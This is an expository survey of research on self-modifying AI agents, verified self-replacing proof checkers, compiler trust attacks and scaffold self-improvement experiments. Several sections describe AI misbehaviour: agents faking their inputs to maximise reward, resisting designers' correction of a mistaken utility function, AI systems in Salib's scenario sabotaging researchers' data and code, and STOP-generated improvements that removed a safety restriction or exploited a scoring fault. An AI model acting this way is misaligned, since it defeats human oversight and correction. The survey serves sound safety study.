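In some situations, a system might choose to change its goals. A system short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. A system in conflict with others might give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so would harm it, and tell them about it to deter them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

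### Tampering with the evidence

A system can keep its utility function and still defeat the function's purpose. If the chess robot's utility is the number in an internal register that counts wins, the robot can raise that number without playing. To prevent this, Omohundro proposes defining utility by what happens in the world, but a system learns about the world only through its inputs.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own inputs. The agents are ideal learners that differ in what they value.

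A reinforcement-learning agent values a reward signal, which is one of its inputs, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

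In Ring and Orseau's model, an agent can use a "delusion box" to alter its own observations. A goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it uses the box to fake them. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking takes three steps and real success takes ten, the box is worth trying once its chance of working exceeds 1/128. An agent that values correct predictions uses the box to make its inputs predictable. Only an agent that values knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because a programmed input teaches it very little. Ring and Orseau say the Gödel machine's proof requirement would not keep an agent from using the box.

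When the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already receives the maximum reward, so its only risk is losing the program that keeps the box running. In a simplified case where the only alternative program earns nothing, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its original code. It would therefore keep its evaluator intact while ignoring what the evaluator was supposed to measure.

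### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied changes to the agent itself. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the utility function or policy it will use next. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent can make any such change at any time, and it values its options in one of three ways:

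```
Hedonistic:  Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h') + γ × V(h'; present policy) ]
Ignorant:    Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h')  + γ × V(h'; present policy) ]
Realistic:   Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h')  + γ × V(h'; next policy)    ]
```

Here h is the history so far, a is the agent's choice, and h' is the history after the environment responds. E is the average over the responses the agent expects. V is the value of everything that follows under the named policy, calculated by the same rule. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each later step.

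A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes it will keep following its present policy even after a rewrite. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but accounts for how the rewrite will change its behaviour.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent's normal play earns an average of 0.6 per step by the original utility function. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 10, normal play is worth 6 in total. If the agent rewrites its utility function, it can still make a good move during that step, but afterwards it has no reason to prefer one move to another and earns 0.1 per step by the original function.

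| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every future step, which gives 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it does, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent expects one good move followed by poor play, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

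The toy program's original judge made the ignorant agent's mistake when it ignored what the candidate's new judge would go on to accept.

### What the realistic agent preserves

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent's later policies all act as well as its first one:

```
Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))     for every step t
```

Q₁ is the realistic value under the original utility function, π₁ is the first policy, and πₜ is the policy in use at step t. The history h can contain any observations, but its actions must be the ones the agent chose.

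The proof is by induction. Suppose an agent with an optimal policy considers installing a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the successor has a lower expected value than the present policy. The agent would therefore not install it.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent would not change its utility function if it modified itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem of Everitt and colleagues also covers changes that neither gain nor lose utility. A realistic agent may make such changes, but its actual behaviour remains optimal. It may even delete its judge, as the lever-pressing Gödel machine did, if this does not reduce its utility.

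Within this model, a safety property persists through unlimited self-modification if every optimal policy has it. This is a real counterexample to the claim that an open-ended system can never have such a guarantee, but it depends on strong assumptions:

- The first policy is exactly optimal.
- The agent knows which of its actions modify it and what the modifications do.
- Neither its utility nor the observations it expects depend on the modifications themselves, apart from their effect on its actions.

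The agent avoids the Löbian obstacle only because it can calculate the value of any successor's entire future, which a real system cannot do for a successor smarter than itself.

The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs either. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic chess agent might leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program to report wins. A successor may also behave badly in histories that the agent's own choices would never produce, which could matter if a hardware fault caused an action the agent had not chosen.

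### Preserving a bad goal

A realistic agent protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a correct one. If the designers try to fix an error in the function, the agent will resist because the correction lowers its expected utility as measured by the uncorrected function. The Gödel machine whose utility function omitted the pump would have the same reason to keep the pump out.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents meant to learn what people value. If learning works by changing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. But that rule may be the only way it can discover that its model of the world is wrong.

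Designers could add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, but this would also discourage harmless changes, such as faster code with the same behaviour. It also would not stop an agent from resisting outside correction, because an agent can do that without modifying itself.

### When the agent makes small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the first policy is only nearly optimal. An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available one. If such an agent can modify itself, the future value it can expect to lose at step t is at most:

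```
min( ε / γ^(t−1),  1 / (1 − γ) )
```

The second term is the most that any agent can lose, since utility is at most 1 per step. Tětek and colleagues show that the actual loss can come within a factor of γ of this limit.

The loss can grow because of discounting. If γ is 0.9, a loss of 10 that begins at step 45 counts as 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, at step 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent sets up a chain of successors that earn the maximum for 44 steps and nothing after that. This plan is within the permitted error when evaluated at step 1. Like the toy program's fatal edit, it does no harm at first, but by step 45 the agent has lost all the value it could still have earned.

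If people cared as little about the distant future as the agent does, they would also consider the loss small. But designers may use discounting only because long-term planning is hard to compute. A fixed agent avoids this decline if its decision procedure stays within ε of the best choice in every situation. A self-modifying agent can lose this protection by replacing the procedure.

Other imperfections behave differently. If the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong information, its possible loss does not grow over time. The table gives the bounds for all four cases, with examples for γ = 0.9:

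| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | For ε = 0.1, rises from 0.1 to 10 by step 45 |
| Utility wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1−γ) | For ε = 0.01, 0.2 out of 10 |
| Predicted probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | For ε = 0.01, about 1.65 out of 10 |
| Discount factor too low | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*) | For γ* = 0.99, about 87 out of 100 |

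In the last row, γ* is the correct discount factor, and k is the number of steps the agent's own discounting takes to halve a reward's value, here about 6.6. This row shows that a constant loss can still be very large. The loss doesn't grow because a perfect optimiser never adopts a change that looks harmful by its own slightly wrong standard.

These are worst cases for agents that can make any modification and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues show that Everitt and colleagues' guarantee can fail even when an agent is almost perfectly rational, but they do not predict that every imperfect agent will decline this way.

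### Changes that undermine learning

A self-modification can also raise utility now and make the system worse at learning later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, divide a learning system into five parts, or axes, that it might modify:

- **Algorithmic:** the training procedure.
- **Representational:** the set of rules the system can learn.
- **Architectural:** the way its components connect.
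- **Substrate:** the kind of machine and memory it runs on.
- **Metacognitive:** the part that selects and approves changes, which includes the judge.

The main result concerns capacity, measured by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the system could fit however they were labelled. A rule that answers "yes" to every number above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because it can give either label to a single number but cannot say "yes" to only the smaller of two numbers. A system with a high enough VC dimension can fit any labels, so its success on past examples is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones.

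Under a standard guarantee from learning theory, a learner given enough examples will probably find a rule close to the best one available to it, whatever the source of the examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee if and only if a single finite limit applies to the capacity of every version it could reach.

A system can cross this boundary by making changes that each raise its utility. Suppose its utility function rewards accuracy on existing data and gives a small bonus for capacity. If the system can always find an edit that adds capacity and fits the data perfectly, it will keep accepting such edits, and its capacity will grow without limit. The proof of this relies on the bonus and assumes that the system accepts any edit that provably raises its immediate utility. A Gödel machine compares whole futures, so it could reject an edit that would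 damage its later learning.

Other changes can damage learning without adding capacity. If a system moves to a machine with a fixed amount of memory, it may no longer be able to store a large enough threshold, so it loses the guarantee even for the simple rule above.

This research is about learning from examples, not whether a system accepts human authority. But people often correct AI systems by giving them examples. A system beyond the capacity limit might still learn the intended lesson from a correction, but the theory would no longer guarantee it.

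The proposed remedy is a gate that accepts a new version only if it reduces error on separate validation data by a set margin and its capacity stays under a cap that grows with the amount of training data. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 40%, the lowest achievable error is 30% and τ is one percentage point, the gate will accept at most ten changes. The designers must fix the cap and the test thresholds before looking at the validation data, so this guarantee does not cover a system that rewrites the gate.

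Wang and colleagues tested the gate in two small simulations with artificial data. In one, a program learned from 150 examples and could switch to increasingly complex polynomials. The researchers randomly flipped 35% of the labels, so even a perfect rule would have had an error of about 35%. The gate ended with a test error of 35.0%, compared with 40.9% for a policy that accepted more complexity whenever training error did not rise. That policy lacked both the cap and the validation test, so the comparison does not show how much the cap contributed.

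The other simulation kept the set of possible rules fixed and limited the total amount of training. The limited version had a smaller gap between its training and test errors.

One objection is that modern neural networks often generalise well even when they have enough capacity to fit almost any labels. Wang and colleagues reply that this may hold for a single model, but the risk accumulates when a system expands its capacity hundreds of times. Their simulations are too simple to show whether the risk accumulates in large networks.

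### Why a system might avoid improving itself

Omohundro expected AI systems to improve themselves while protecting their goals. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that these aims conflict. A more capable successor with different goals could compete with the original for resources or destroy it, just as a misaligned AI could threaten people. Salib writes of AI systems "fearing" this, but means only that they would act as if they did.

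Training a successor on the same objective may not avoid the danger, because a trained system can end up pursuing something that merely accompanied reward during training. This problem is called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

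Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal into clips. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips but fails by the original's learned goal. Exact copies carry a different risk, because if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy is a competitor. Moving to faster hardware is safer for the AI, though Salib suspects that a large increase in speed could change its priorities too.

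Whether a system would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expected recognising the danger to come first and alignment last, because most people could follow the argument about risk, few could advance AI research, and nobody had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems could influence the decision.

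The argument also holds only if the danger outweighs the benefit. Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it stays as it is, 300 with a successor that shares the goal, and none with a successor that doesn't. It should improve itself if the chance of preserving the goal is above one-third. So a system may choose to improve itself even if it fully understands the danger.

Competition makes improvement more attractive. If rivals would leave the unimproved system with only 20 units, the required chance falls to 20/300, or about 7%. Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate better than people because there would be few of them at first and they could show each other their code. But sharing code helps only if they can understand it, including any goals that training produced. Salib assumes that such goals are very hard to read when arguing that alignment won't be easy,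 and concedes in a footnote that this could also hinder cooperation.

A system could also misjudge the risk. Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain the argument for AI risk, but a system that can explain an argument may not act on it. Overconfidence about a successor's goals would have the same effect as failing to see the danger.

A system whose goals have not yet formed would have nothing to protect. Salib applies the argument only to systems with some model of their own goals, and warns that people might use less aware systems to improve AI. The argument is also weaker for an agent that edits only its scaffold, because the model's weights and any goals stored in them stay the same.

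A system that is reluctant to improve itself could still be unsafe for people. In Salib's scenario, AI systems that want to stop human researchers from building more capable models might corrupt the researchers' data, damage their hardware or add bugs to their code.

### From ideal agents to trained systems

The theorems apply to agents that evaluate every choice with a definite utility function. Omohundro argued that advanced systems would come to resemble such agents because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. But a system has reason to fix an inconsistency only if keeping it would waste more resources than fixing it would use, so a trained system might keep many of them.

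A trained system with consistent goals may not have the goals its designers intended. The key-collecting AI shows that knowing the training objective is not enough to know what a system has learned to pursue. If such a system protected its goals, it might protect the wrong ones.

The theorem applies only when the agent can choose the change and foresee its effects, so it doesn't imply that an AI system's goals will survive further training. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent that learns by a standard method such as Q-learning, which updates its estimates of how good each action is, does not modify itself. It follows one fixed policy that includes the rule for learning.

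The theory is more useful to engineers as a guide to possible failures than as a guarantee. An agent that edits its own judge might score the edit by the new judge's standard, like the hedonistic agent, or overlook how the edit will affect its later decisions, like the ignorant one. Engineers can check for both faults in the code that approves changes without knowing whether the language model inside the agent has a utility function.

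## Verified programs that replaced their own checkers

Nobody can build the ideal agents of the previous section, but Milawa is a working program that replaces its own proof checker and provably keeps a safety property. As a theorem prover, it finds and checks mathematical proofs. The proof checker is the part that determines whether a proof is valid, and the safety property is that Milawa never accepts a false statement. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) presents Milawa as a simplified version of ACL2, a prover that engineers use to verify hardware and software. ACL2 relies on a large amount of unverified code, and Davis lists dozens of reasoning errors that its developers fixed between 1998 and 2009.

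### The first checker and the switch

Milawa's kernel, the core that everything else depends on, is 1,700 lines of Lisp. About half of it defines `logic.proofp`, a function that takes an alleged proof and returns true or false. A proof is a tree of steps, each with a conclusion, the rule that justifies it and the smaller proofs it builds on. `logic.proofp` checks every step against a short list of primitive rules. The rest of the kernel is mainly a loop that reads commands, such as those to define a function or accept a theorem.

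One of these commands, `switch`, replaces `logic.proofp` with a different checker. As Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain, the kernel carries out the command only if the checker now in use has accepted a proof of the "fidelity claim" for the new one:

```
For every x:
  if new-proofp accepts x,
  then there is a p such that logic.proofp accepts p
       and p has the same conclusion as x.
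```

This rule blocks the toy program's fatal edit. For a checker that accepts everything, the fidelity claim would imply that every formula, including "true equals false", has a proof in Milawa's logic. Not every formula does, so a sound checker never accepts a proof of that claim. A checker that rejects everything satisfies the claim, and Davis and Myreen note that installing one would be perfectly safe but useless.

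The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the computer runs a program. Milawa's logic is a simple dialect of Lisp, so the kernel can use the same definition as an axiom and as code to compile. This gives Milawa the causal connection that Smith required.

### Eleven levels

New checkers are useful because proofs from primitive rules are extremely long. Suppose a proof has to turn "A or B" into "B or A". Davis calls `logic.proofp` Level 1, and at Level 1 this takes three lines:

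```
1.  A or B            given
2.  (not A) or A      true for any A
3.  B or A            from 1 and 2, by the cut rule
```

The cut rule takes "A or B" and "(not A) or C" and gives "B or C". When C is A, the rule turns "A or B" and "(not A) or A" into "B or A", which makes a three-line proof in Level 1. Level 2 accepts this swap as a single step. To justify this, Davis wrote a function that produces the three lines for any A and B, and proved that Level 1 always accepts them. Level 2 adds 26 rules of this kind, and the proof of its fidelity is 1.7 gigabytes.

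Later levels add bigger steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or simplifying it with known equations. At Level 11, one step can apply a whole series of proof-finding methods. Level 1 checks the proof of Level 2's fidelity, Level 2 checks the proof of Level 3's, and so on, because a Level 1 proof of Level 11's fidelity would have been far too large for Davis's computers. The table shows the resources needed to prove the same moderately difficult theorem at several levels. A cons is a pair of items, the unit from which Lisp builds its data.

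| Level | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction failed after using 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 million conses | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 million | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 million | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 million | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 million | 3 minutes |

Every fidelity claim compares the new checker with Level 1, even when another level checks the proof. Small losses therefore can't build up from one replacement to the next the way they do in bio-creep.

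Davis found the fidelity proofs with the finished theorem prover, before there was any reason to trust it. This was harmless because the lower levels checked everything the prover produced. Davis did not think a prover's own confirmation of its fidelity would be convincing by itself, and compared it to asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

Let □₁A mean that Level 1 accepts some proof of A, and □ₙA that Level n does. Two statements are easy to confuse:

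```
□ₙA → □₁A      whatever Level n accepts, Level 1 could have proved
□₁A → A        whatever Level 1 proves is true
```

By Löb's theorem, Milawa's logic can prove the second statement only for formulas it already proves. The file-tidying program got stuck here because it tried to show that its successor's conclusions would be true. `switch` requires only the first statement, which is an ordinary fact about two programs that manipulate symbols. In *Milawa*, a summary of a talk, Moore stresses that nobody has to produce the Level 1 proof. Davis proved that the proof exists, though it may be too large to write down.

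Someone still has to show that whatever Level 1 proves is true. Davis does this from outside the system, with a conventional mathematical argument that the axioms are true and that each rule derives only true statements from true ones. Level 1 is simple enough for other people to check the argument and the code.

The drawback of this approach is that no level can prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove with unlimited time and memory. An agent built the same way could approve a successor that reasons much faster, but not one that reasons from new axioms. Model polymorphism allows an agent to prove that its successor's actions are safe, but only by assuming that large cardinals exist.

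Milawa's self-modification is limited in two other ways. The loop that requires the fidelity proof never changes, like `step` in the toy program. Davis also designed all the checkers, so Milawa did not invent its own improvements.

### Verification down to the machine code

Davis and Myreen then used another prover, HOL4, to verify that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that the Lisp system running the kernel executes it correctly. Existing Lisp systems were too complicated to verify, so they built their own, Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code.

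Together, these results show that when the kernel runs on Jitawa, every formula it prints as a theorem is true, whatever input it receives. That includes every series of `switch` commands, even those an AI system might write. This is a counterexample to the claim that a program that changes its own checker can never have a guarantee, although the guarantee here covers only mathematical formulas.

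The theorem allows Milawa to stop with an error message at any point, so a program that always stopped immediately would satisfy it. To show that Milawa does more, Davis and Myreen ran the whole sequence up to Level 11 on Jitawa, which took five days. While working on the proof, they also found two minor bugs in the kernel, which many careful people had already read. Neither bug appears to have caused the kernel to accept a false theorem.

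Davis and Myreen list what a sceptic could still doubt. HOL4 might have accepted a faulty proof because of a bug in its code, the compiler that built it or the hardware. The processor might not behave like their model of it. The operating system might fail to protect Milawa from other programs. The formal definitions might not capture what Davis and Myreen intended, in which case the two proved the wrong theorem.

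### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and programmers often write a language's compiler in the language itself, so that each version compiles the next. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how this can hide an attack. A corrupted compiler can insert a flaw into another program and copy its own corruption into every new version of itself. The source code of both programs is clean, so reading it won't reveal the problem.

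Reynolds's warning about meta-circular interpreters applies here, since a fault in the host passes unnoticed into whatever it produces. If a self-modifying system builds its successor with its own tools, inspecting the successor's source code is not enough to rule out such a fault.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect such an attack with a second compiler:

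1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies, though its machine code will probably look different.
2. Compile the same source code again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The two compiled versions should match if the suspect compiler compiled itself from that source code and contains no hidden addition, and differ if it does contain one. The test requires that compiling the same code twice always gives the same output, and that the second compiler does not contain the same corruption. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but the source code could still be wrong.

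CakeML, a compiler for a version of the programming language ML, offers stronger assurance. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL. According to *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)* (2018), a memoir of a pioneer of the field, they then used HOL itself to translate the compiler into machine code. This gave them a working compiler and a proof that the code it generates is correct, without relying on another compiler.

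Kumar (2016) added a verified kernel for a HOL prover that runs on CakeML. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a complete prover built on this work, with a soundness proof that extends to its machine code. These proofs still depend on HOL4, a model of the processor and the formal definition of the language. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that the dependence on HOL4 is circular, because HOL4 is itself an ML program.

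### Provers that formalise their own logic

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a prover can verify about its own logic. Davis and Myreen describe how John Harrison worked around this limit for HOL Light, a prover with a kernel of only about 400 lines, by using a stronger logic to prove a weaker one consistent. He added an axiom to HOL to prove ordinary HOL consistent, and he used ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed.

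*Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes how someone could edit a theorem in HOL Light to state something different from what HOL Light had proved. This was possible because HOL Light runs on OCaml, a language that at the time let programs alter a piece of text after creating it.

The MetaRocq project produced a verified checker for the prover Rocq, called Coq until 2025. MetaRocq's developers had to assume that every computation in Rocq's logic eventually finishes. Rocq cannot prove this itself, because termination implies that the logic is consistent.

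Lean, the prover behind many recent AI-written proofs, has less formal assurance. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean itself. It can check Lean's entire mathematics library and is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Proving the checker correct requires several properties of Lean's logic that Carneiro downgraded from theorems to conjectures after finding an error in an earlier proof. The project has since verified parts of the checker, but a January 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, reported that nobody had formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound.

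Carneiro notes that Lean 3's kernel never had a reported soundness bug. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel without a fidelity proof, mainly to make it faster. The changes introduced some soundness bugs, and the earlier soundness proof no longer applied directly.

Another soundness bug came to light in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's kernel only because the kernel failed to check part of certain data-type definitions. Lean (2026) confirmed that a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving a report with a minimal example.

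Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that Carneiro's checker had the same bug because its code for these definitions was translated from the official kernel's. Nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently, did not have that bug, but its week-old version had an unrelated one that the false disproof also exploited. A second checker is good protection when its faults differ from the first's, as in Wheeler's test, but an AI system that searches for accepted proofs may find a way past both.

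### What a neural network lacks

Milawa's replacement checkers are safe because they must all meet the same formal specification, no new checker can accept more than Level 1 could prove, and people established Level 1's soundness from outside the system. Neural networks currently have none of these advantages.

Milawa's rules define exactly what counts as a valid proof, but no comparable definition exists for an honest answer or a harmless plan. Without one, developers have no precise claim to prove about a new judge's fidelity.

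Limiting the successor is also difficult. Developers usually retrain a network to do things the old one couldn't. Even if they wanted a language-model judge to approve only what its predecessor would have approved, they would need a proof covering every possible input, and nobody has produced one for a large language model. People also can't check the first version as they checked Level 1, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

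A small, fixed checker written in ordinary code can check a network's actions before they are carried out, and its soundness doesn't depend on how the network works. *Keel* (2026) describes such a checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. Each program comes with a certificate, a proof that it is safe to run. In one test, the existing checker let in two programs with forged certificates, while Keel rejected the forgeries and accepted genuine certificates. Keel would work the same way on programs written by an AI system, but it protects only the properties that a certificate covers.

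### Cheaper proofs and missing specifications

Verification on this scale has taken a lot of work. Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years, and the proofs that connect Keel to its final C code and bound its running time are fourteen times as long as the program itself.

AI is reducing the work needed to verify programs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved the translation correct for every possible input. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the first version of the Lean proofs for *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026), a paper on programming languages. With a sound checker, no one has to trust the person or AI that wrote a proof, just as Davis could use the Milawa prover before trusting it. If proofs become easy enough to produce, a self-modifying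 system could supply one with every change to its code.

The main objection is that nobody has a formal specification of alignment, and making proofs easier to produce does not provide one. "Deletes nothing outside the folder" is fairly easy to define formally, but "does what people would want" is not. The researchers who used Claude Fable 5 compared the definitions and theorem statements with their paper themselves, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem matches what they meant. An AI system could draft a specification of alignment too, but people would have to judge whether it captured what they wanted, and a second prover or better hardware would not help them do that.

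## Experiments with agents that rewrite their code while the judge stays fixed

A human designed Milawa's replacement checkers, and each needed a proof. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that write their own successors and use test scores instead of proofs.

In these agents, the language model's weights are frozen and only the scaffold can change. The scaffold is a set of text files, so the agent can show the model a copy, ask for an improvement and save the result as a new agent. The new agent uses the same model but may behave quite differently, because its scaffold gives the model different instructions, better tools or more attempts at each problem.

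Nobody knows how to prove that such an edit is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on how the model was trained. The researchers therefore run each new version on a benchmark and count the problems it solves. In terms of the toy file-tidying program, `solve` and `revise` can change but `judge` cannot.

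### Early systems

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a utility function, asks a language model for better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest utility. Since an improver is also a piece of code, they could run it on itself:

```
improver1 = improver0(meta_utility, improver0, model)
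improver2 = improver1(meta_utility, improver1, model)
```

An improver's meta-utility is the average utility of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. With GPT-4 as the model, scores rose over the first few rounds on a problem about finding a hidden rule in noisy bit strings. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five other tasks, including a standard logic problem on which it scored 75% instead of 21%. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average scores fell. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so it uses even a bad one to write the next version.

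Early signs of trouble also appeared with GPT-4. A fault in one scoring function let a program earn an impossibly high score, and about 0.4% of 10,000 proposed improvements removed a safety restriction.

*Gödel Agent* (2024) describes a single agent that both performs tasks and changes its own logic. The agent does this by "monkey patching", or replacing parts of a program while it runs (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Its creators warned that such an agent might eventually become too complex to understand itself and so lose the ability to improve.

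### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and a file editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
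3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark problems. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.

These stages are for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used smaller stages for Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

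The choice of parent is random, but some agents are more likely to win than others. Each agent has a weight:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 × (score - 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + children)
```

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. For an archive of three agents, this gives:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
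|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The benchmark score affects how often an agent reproduces, but a child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This turned out to be useful, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their parents.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20.0%. It had acquired an editor that could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and asked a model to choose the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what had mattered:

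| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the agents get better at coding but never use that skill to edit themselves. That version still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, so using the improved skill for self-editing accounts for at most about a third of the gain. A complete SWE-bench run also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement, so the comparison isn't at equal cost.

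The 38.0% on Polyglot is probably too high as well. It comes from 50 problems that the system used to compare agents, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. The same agent solved 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent solved about 14% of each set.

The evidence that the improvements generalise is mixed. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, and when the researchers gave it a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, compared with the starting agent's 19.0%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only a little over one point with either of two other models. Test information may also have leaked, because o1 received the benchmark's private tests when it suggested improvements. The researchers inspected the edits and found no memorised answers.

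### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the correlation was only 0.285, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

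Their system therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

```
                    problems solved by the agent and its descendants
clade score  =  --------------------------------------------------------
                   problems attempted by the agent and its descendants
```

Suppose agent A solves 6 problems out of 10, and its two children solve 2 and 3. Agent B solves only 4, but its children solve 6 and 7. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its children) has solved 11 of 30 problems (37%), while B's has solved 17 of 30 (57%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually pick B as the next parent.

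For each agent, the system draws a random success rate from the range that fits its clade's record, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The range is wider for clades with fewer tests, so a clade that scored low on a few tests, and may have been unlucky, still gets chances. The system also gives agents test problems one at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 100 tests, that allows about 16 agents.

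The clade score predicted later improvement much better, with a correlation of 0.778 on the same 60 problems. This correlation gives more weight to agents that were tested more. Without the weighting, it drops to 0.512, not far above the 0.444 for SICA, a similar self-improving coding agent.

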